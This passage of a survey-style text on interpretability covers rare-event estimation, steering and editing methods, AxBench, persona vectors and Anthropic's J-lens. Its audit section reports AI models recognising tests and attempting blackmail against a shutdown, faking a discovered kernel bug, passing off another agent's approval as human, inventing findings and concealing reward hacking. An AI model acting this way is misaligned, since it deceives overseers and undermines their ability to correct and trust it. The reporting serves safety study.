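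Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that produces the output. The other two methods avoid the search by extrapolating from ordinary activations. The simpler one records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to shrink by 5 standard deviations to reach zero, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under the bell curve.

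The other extrapolation method splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose the model outputs the target only if both parts are unusually large, and each is large on 1 input in 1,000. In 10,000 runs, we would see each part large about ten times but probably never both together. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 have two large parts, so the estimated probability is 1 in a million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

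Wu and Hilton compared the estimates with the true probabilities using the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling, which they represented by the best constant guess. They remain interested in extrapolation because it might work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the output.

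Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a problem with this comparison. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown risk could not do this. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

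loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula gives the earlier loss.

They also propose an estimator that breaks the rare event into steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for seven thresholds, the probability is 1 in 10 million. At each step, the method discards the activations that fall short and generates new ones near those that remain. It does this using a model of what normal activations look like, so its estimates are only as accurate as that model.

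Which estimator is better depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator did better than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate rare events. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not. Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs.

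The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, that an algorithm which uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. The explanation of that structure would be for an algorithm rather than a person, and *Competing with sampling* accepts that it may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. Success would therefore improve forecasts without providing the short causal model that most interpretability researchers want.

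The new method calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the layers, without running the network on any particular input. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output of ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would take about 20,000 runs to estimate this to within 1%. In a deep network, the distributions become too complicated to track exactly, so the method approximates them. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that such estimates are much more accurate than random sampling for wide feed-forward networks, and also demonstrates the method on rare outputs. These networks have random weights, however, and for a trained language model the approximation would also have to capture the structure the model has learned.

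## Controlling behaviour through the explanation

If an explanation lets us correctly predict what a network will do, it should also help us find what to change to get different behaviour. But people often change networks by trial and error, without an explanation. To judge whether a change shows understanding, we need to know how it was made, how well it works, and what else it alters.

### Four ways to change a model

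**Steering** adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

The user chooses the strength α, and the software usually adds the same vector αv to the activations at every token. The simplest way to find v is to take the difference in means. Researchers record activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

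**Clamping** holds a dictionary entry at a chosen strength c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure: encode the activation, overwrite the entry's strength, decode, and add back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, this is the same as

h_new = h + (c − z)d

where z is the entry's current strength and d is its direction. Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that varies by token. If c is 10, the software adds 10 units of d where the entry is inactive and 3 units where it is already at 7. Clamping to zero ablates the entry.

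**Editing weights** makes a change permanent and can aim it at particular inputs. Suppose the vector k reaches a weight matrix W when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and we want the matrix to output u instead of Wk. The smallest change that does this is

W_new = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

The edit doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to k, but an input of the same length as k whose cosine with k is 0.2 gets a fifth of the change that k gets. An edit about the Eiffel Tower can therefore also change the model's outputs about other landmarks.

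**Changing training** is the least direct method. Developers can add or remove training examples, penalise activity along an internal direction, or steer the model while it trains.

### Why large strengths go wrong

Suppose the model's answer leads another by 2.0 logits, and each unit of a steering vector's strength lowers the lead by 0.5. A strength of 4 should produce a tie. A strength of 5 gives 2.0 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the other answer is ahead, with odds of about 1.6 to 1.

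This estimate assumes that every unit of strength has the same effect as the first. Suppose half of the effect comes from weakening a neuron whose activation reaches zero at a strength of 2. Beyond that, each unit lowers the lead by only 0.25. At a strength of 5 the total reduction is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, and the original answer still leads by 0.25. The effect per unit can also change because attention shifts or because other components compensate, as they do after an ablation.

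Raising the strength damages the text, partly because layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose that length is 10, and we add a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. Rescaling then shrinks everything else in the stream by about 11% at a strength of 5, and by about 55% at a strength of 20. If the right ending of a word led a wrong one by 3 logits, a strength of 20 cuts its lead to 1.3, and the chance of the wrong ending rises from about 5% to 21%. The vector's own effect also levels off, because after rescaling it can never turn a lead into a deficit of more than about 5 logits.

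Experiments show the same pattern. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers models towards fear or sadness and away from toxic language. As the steering strength grows, the effect levels off, while the text becomes sharply more repetitive and less natural. A common explanation is that strong steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its theory. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code and can therefore discard some of the abnormal activity. Under steering, this model's fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary model's, and its best score for expressing the target concept was higher (about 0.23 against 0.18).

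Users still find the right strength for a steering vector by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes. Some vectors don't work at any strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering towards certain concepts moved the model away from them.

### AxBench

Before 2025, most studies of steering tested a few methods on small tasks of their own. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope dictionary entries, so each had an entry that was supposed to represent it. The methods that need training data used 144 examples per concept, written by a language model.

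In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Full marks on all three give a score of 2, and marks of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the score 0, so a fluent essay about the bridge scores 0 if the user asked for a recipe. For each concept, the researchers tested 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the best, and scored it on five other instructions.

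A separate test measured how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
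| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, and its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one. The difference in means scored about the same in both. ReFT-r1 offered the best trade-off among the steering methods at every strength, but it was still far behind prompting in the larger model.

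The table also shows that detecting a concept and producing it are different problems. A linear probe detects concepts about as well as any method but steers very poorly. Choosing the dictionary entry that detects the concept best greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering.

AxBench is a limited test of control. Getting a model to mention a bridge is a different kind of task from getting it to be honest or cautious. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the automatic labels describe single words or tokens, so some of the dictionaries' poor results may be due to bad labels.

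### Better entries and broader tests

The replies focused on how to choose dictionary entries. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each entry two scores, both based on the tokens that the entry's direction makes more likely when multiplied directly by the model's final matrix. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the entry, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model generates when steered with the entry. Entries with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered poorly even when their labels looked relevant.

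To get better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the dictionary entry that was active on the posts with that tag. With these labels, steering with dictionary entries in Gemma 2 9B worked about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench on several forums, though not as well as prompting. The entries did nearly as well without a filter based on the output score, which surprised the researchers. Labels based only on when an entry is active can therefore be useful for steering if they are accurate enough.

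The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the new concepts were common topics for which the dictionary had a good match. Prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend using steering in products, because they regard it as controlled damage to the model.

Splitting is another reason a single entry may not be enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the entries with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Other entries that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept can steer about as well, and adding them may help.

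Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made a broader comparison. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured effects on general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety, as well as on fluency. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance to the instruction | Loss in fluency | Overall gain kept in other languages |
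|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The first three columns of numbers are on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a newer method that steers at every layer and learns how strongly to steer at each token. It expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting did and had a higher overall score on AxBench. Dictionary entries gained so little in this test that they fell below the cut-off for the published table.

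When Yang and colleagues counted all the side effects, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage, in both models. This conclusion depends partly on how they weighted the side effects. Users can also adjust the strength of steering continuously and reach stronger effects than the prompts did, an advantage the ranking doesn't capture. But for most users who only want a change in behaviour, these results favour a prompt, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

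### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layers causal tests identified as storing a fact in a network were not a guide to the best layers for editing it. By then, many researchers were checking a claimed location by editing it and seeing whether the output changed. Hase and colleagues argue that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether it would work better elsewhere.

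A causal test is meant to locate the places a network uses to recall a fact, but an edit elsewhere can still change the answer, because it only has to outweigh the recalled fact somewhere before the output. For example, if layers 5 to 8 add 4 logits to "Paris", an edit that makes layer 15 add 6 logits to "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 15 previously had nothing to do with the fact.

Later results are consistent with this. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits often worked as well at random attention heads as at those that seemed to store truthfulness. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Location still matters in some way, since in AxBench the difference in means scored nearly twice as high at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. But Wu and colleagues found this by trying both layers, not from an explanation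 of what the layers do.

A place to intervene that works for one set of prompts may also fail on another. Munigety reworded the sentences in which GPT-2 has to supply the right name. The most important attention head kept nearly all of its effect, with its recovery score falling from 1.02 to 0.96. The dictionary entries for particular names often stayed active on the expected names but lost much of their influence on the answer. After such a change, a monitor based on these entries might still work, but an edit based on them would not.

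### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and change character traits such as flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It automatically collects activations from responses that do and do not show the trait, and uses the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the vector. Projecting a new activation onto the vector measures how strongly the trait is present.

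Steering is useful when fine-tuning changes a model's character in ways its developers did not intend. Suppose the average reading for flattery rises from 1.0 to 3.5 during training. The developers could subtract 2.5 units of the flattery vector whenever the model runs. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards. If fitting the training examples requires a reading of 3.5 and the added vector already supplies 2.5, the weights should change little in that direction. When the developers remove the vector, the reading should return to about 1.0.

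Chen and colleagues found that shifts along the vectors correlated with changes in the models' traits after fine-tuning, and that the vectors could flag training examples likely to cause such changes. Subtracting the vector after training could have the side effect of lowering scores on a test of general knowledge, while adding it during training did less harm.

Changing one trait may alter another, which a general-knowledge test would not show. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit two open models and found that some pairs of traits interfere when combined. This happened only when steering could change both traits. Traits that the models already showed by default stayed stable. The paper concludes that a map of how the traits relate would describe them more accurately than a set of independent sliders.

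### Forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) produced something close to such a map. They made difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, and tested them in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered with each vector that reliably changed the behaviour it was made for, and a language model scored the effect on all the other behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the effects they tested were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, while random vectors had almost no effect.

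The similarity between two vectors' directions, which people often use to judge whether one will affect the other, can't predict this in general. The similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, but their effects on each other can be opposite. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

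Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the effects from text that the models wrote without steering. They fitted a matrix T that predicts the activation at a later layer from the one where steering takes place, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

effect of i on j ∝ (T vᵢ) · rⱼ

Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the formula can represent one-way effects. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less successful at ranking all the side effects of a vector, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, while repeated measurements agreed at 0.79 or better. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering predicted the size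 of the effects better than the formula did.

These forecasts can help a user decide which behaviours to check before using a vector. But a fitted matrix does not explain why thoroughness and uncertainty interact, and it gives only a rough idea of how to change one without the other.

### What control through understanding requires

Researchers can influence a language model with a vector they found by trial and error. To control the model through understanding, they have to derive their intervention from a causal model of the network, state in advance what the intervention will change and what it will leave alone, and then check both predictions on new inputs.

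The determinant errors show the difference. The default push towards a minus in Qwen-2.5-72B, and the layer that counteracts it, give a simple causal model:

lead of the minus = evidence from earlier layers + default push − correction

Suppose the minus sign's lead over the plus sign, in logits, is the earlier evidence + 3 − the correction, where 3 is the default push towards minus. In one case, the right sign is a plus, the evidence is −1 and the correction is only 1, so minus leads by 1 and the model makes a mistake. In another, the right sign is a minus, the evidence is −0.5 and the correction is 0, so minus leads by 2.5 and the model is correct. Removing the default push would fix the first case by changing the lead to −2, but it would cause a mistake in the second by changing the lead to −0.5. Tripling the correction would also fix the first case, because −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, and would leave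 the second unchanged.

The causal model therefore gives us reason to choose the second change and to expect that correct minus signs will survive it. Adjusting a vector until the wrong minus signs disappeared would give us no such reason. The vector might even be one of the spurious directions that steer a model without being part of its normal computation. The prediction would still need testing, including on texts without mathematics, because the correcting layer probably has other functions.

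### Published cases

None of the studies discussed so far meets this whole standard in a general-purpose language model, though several meet parts of it.

Munigety wrote down hypotheses before running the experiments, which is good practice. But the ablation hypothesis allowed for a large effect, a partial effect or no effect, so no result could have contradicted it.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, tested more carefully whether their intervention left other behaviour intact. They selected neurons and dictionary entries that are more active on more story-like texts, and ablated them in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out texts, ablation damaged Llama's predictions more when the text was more story-like. The correlation was 0.84 for dictionary entries, compared with 0.04 for random sets of the same size. Ablating the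 entries also impaired story completion but did not do comparable damage on control questions about science. However, the researchers chose these components by correlation and had no causal model of how they work together.

Interchange interventions on price comparison or addition tasks meet more of the standard, because the causal model predicts the result of every swap. However, the search for the right directions is trained on those same predictions, and the test covers no other tasks.

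Among feature circuits, the Dallas example comes closest to controlling behaviour through the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues' graph indicated what each intervention should change and what it should leave alone, and their tests confirmed both predictions. But the graph didn't determine how strongly to change the features, and the tests covered one kind of question rather than the model's wider behaviour. The same method also gave the wrong new value in one of the addition tests.

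The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found meets the first requirement well, since they used it to correctly predict two kinds of mistake. But they changed the text rather than the network, and the model was small and trained to be sparse.

Agarwal and colleagues fixed the most in advance, choosing target layers and pass marks before they scored new cases. But knowing where each model determines the sign was not enough to predict how often the intervention would correct it.

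## From single behaviours to a whole model

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, and researchers find only about a quarter of these graphs satisfying. An explanation of a whole model would have to cover every input, including tasks that take thousands of tokens and many tool calls.

### What grows between one prompt and a model

In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features are active on each token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 active features, and up to 2.8 million pairs of them might be connected. A 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000 active features and up to 28 billion such pairs. Pruning the longer prompt's graph to a tenth of its nodes would still leave about 23,500 nodes.

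An account of the model also needs connections that hold on all inputs, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. The direct connection between two features at the same token is a fixed number, but a connection between tokens depends on attention, which changes with the prompt. In the earlier example, "Dallas" raised the input of "Texas" by 0.2 per unit of strength. If the first of the two heads had attended elsewhere, the figure would have been −0.1. So we can't describe this connection without explaining when each head attends to "Dallas". Even the fixed connections are hard to interpret, because the features' directions overlap, which gives nonzero weights to pairs of features that are never active together.

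Long outputs are also hard to explain, because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. In the determinant example, the model wrote one wrong sign and carried it through everything that followed. A graph for the final answer could correctly trace it back to the minus sign without showing why the model wrote that sign. Explaining that would take a second graph, and someone would first have to find the token where the error began. When a model works as an agent, the cause may be even further back. An agent that reports a made-up software bug may have decided to make it up after a search failed fifty steps earlier.

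The work also takes a lot of human time. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit, in small models trained to be easy to interpret. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which one task took months. The components the study identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Even at a day each, 1,000 behaviours would take one person about four working years.

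Researchers can respond by describing the model more coarsely, or by giving some of the work to other models.

### A workspace inside the model

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a coarse description of several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started from a neuroscience theory that most brain processes run separately and outside awareness. According to the theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when a shared "global workspace" broadcasts it to many of these processes. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in language models, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

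Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream h at one layer would change the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream / small change in h)
word scores = W × rescaled(Jh)

W is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The lens replaces the remaining layers with one fixed matrix and lists the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the logit of "8" by 0.9 in a question about legs and by 0 in two other contexts, and raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 in the same three contexts. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the lens labels this direction "spider" rather than "8".

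Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector at each layer. At a typical token, about 25 of these vectors are active above chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few such vectors can produce. Its contents are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Earlier contents are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token.

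#### Swapping what the model has in mind

After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose the activation has a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant". Swapping these two numbers and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged makes the model answer 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping in a random alternative gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

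The "ant" vector might have represented the number of legs rather than the animal, as with the swap from Dallas to Oakland. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

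They then tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They computed a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other test used two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | Expected new answer to a two-step question |
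|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first test and roughly 10–15% in the second. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%.

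A shared workspace should also let many different computations use the same vector. For example, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

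#### What the J-space is not needed for

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also tracks the length of a line to break it at the right place, but this count appears in the J-space only if a question requires it.

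In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but when they used the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On mathematical word problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps serve some of the workspace's function. If so, an explanation of a long answer has to include the text as well as the activations.

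If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, as the theory holds, then teaching it what to say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when nobody asks. To test this, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

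This comes closer than most published work to the standard of control described in the last section, because the researchers derived the change from their account of the model and tested it in new contexts. But Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, thinks other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training, so he regards it as weak evidence for this theory (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, 2026).

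#### What the description leaves out

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, such as how "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong together when they appear in the same list. Some lists make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what causes a representation to enter the J-space. In Nanda's terms, the lens finds variables but generally not the algorithm that computes them. Anthropic notes in its summary of the paper that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

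The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory see many parallels but point out that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a thought in the brain. They also asked for evidence that information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about the start of the workspace they settled close to one country or the other.

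Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, but the results were mixed. Tests with several languages succeeded, while those on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these questions gave no clear evidence of an intermediate step. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt on a much smaller, older model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace depends on model size.

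### What automated agents can do

Language models can now build some of the tools as well as label features. Nanda reports that a coding agent, given the workspace paper, reproduced the lens fairly well. He recommends checking such a lens on questions with known intermediate steps and reading some of the results. He adds that making sure the agent has implemented these checks correctly is harder.

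Building the lens takes little enough compute to be practical for large models. Nanda's team built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 chips, using only four prompts. Training a transcoder for a far smaller model can take thousands of hours on one chip, though the transcoder provides far more detail.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model's behaviour. According to Nanda's review, the lens was moderately more useful than sparse autoencoders in some settings and about as useful as natural language autoencoders. It did much worse on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and on cases where a model unexpectedly switched languages.

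The answers treated as correct in this test are uncertain, because they depend on natural language autoencoders, which can produce false statements. The two tools may also make the same errors, since both rely on how the model represents words. Zhong and colleagues had a more reliable check for their research agent, because its methods had to improve forecasts of a model's decisions.

### Internal evidence in model audits

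Before release, developers test whether a model behaves badly when it has the opportunity, but these tests can mislead if the model recognises them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being evaluated. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

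In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined the same problem with the lens. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

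Nanda has doubts about this intervention because removing the vectors may only stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, and what the model writes affects what it does next. The experiment would then provide less evidence about what the model recognised but did not write. It still shows that the clean result of the ordinary test depended partly on the model treating the scenario as fake.

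Some other cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to write about adding the bug. In another, the model had a second agent approve an action and then used the approval as if a human had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message.

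An auditor who read these transcripts closely could have noticed both actions without the lens, but the lens adds some evidence that the model represented what it was doing as deceptive and was not just confused. Opus 4.5 ignored made-up search results about Anthropic and reported different findings that it had invented. The words "fake" and "injection" in the lens suggest that it took the results for an attempt to manipulate it, an explanation that would have been harder to guess without the lens.

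Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens can detect a hidden goal, using a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to conceal that it does so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's J-space even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model. Nanda was very impressed, but he warns that such narrow training may make a model represent its special topic all the time, which a goal acquired in ordinary training might not do. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it, as line-breaking does.

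### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers who try to reverse engineer a network almost completely assume that it consists of parts people can understand, and that solving each part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Cammarata compares the process to solving a crossword. Supporters can cite his claim that most neurons are readable, and the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, although that model is still far from fully explained.

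Safety is another argument for explaining the whole model. A single successful method can find a bad plan, but ruling out all such plans requires knowing what the rest of the network does. Nanda gives the example of a dangerous plan spread over two harmless-looking neurons, although he no longer directs his own team towards complete understanding.

That team, at Google DeepMind, announced its change of course in the 2025 post. Its members argue that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress and should test it on "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and a clear connection to a practical goal. Their main evidence is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of their 2024. They improved measures such as reconstruction error but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the one in which the autoencoders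 did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also recommends trying simple methods first and designing new ones only when those have failed. One example is the audit of Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, describes the most ambitious vision of the field as "probably dead". The team is more cautious in the post. It can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and does not want all such work to stop.

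One reader of the post objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and might have given up if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. Another reader replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but wants a practical test before it goes on too long. Such a test can be misleading, since a method may fail because it is immature or succeed because the task is too easy.

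Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a complete explanation is possible. They regard language models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, we could probably have built a far simpler model instead. A summary will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

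As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that disappointed. For example, some maps seemed to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, but they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the classifier's weights with random numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor and steer models directly.

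Their argument about size is strong against explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but few researchers need an explanation that short. An auditor could use a very long explanation by reading only the part about one behaviour. A short explanation of one behaviour can also include unusual cases, as when the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two kinds of mistake. Other short explanations leave such cases out, as the circuit that completes "Mary" did with most of GPT-2's errors.

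The record has also improved since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025. But the tools that most clearly helped the audits were steering vectors and the lens, which describe patterns across many neurons and don't trace complete circuits. These successes therefore support the kind of work Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend at least as much as they support reverse engineering.
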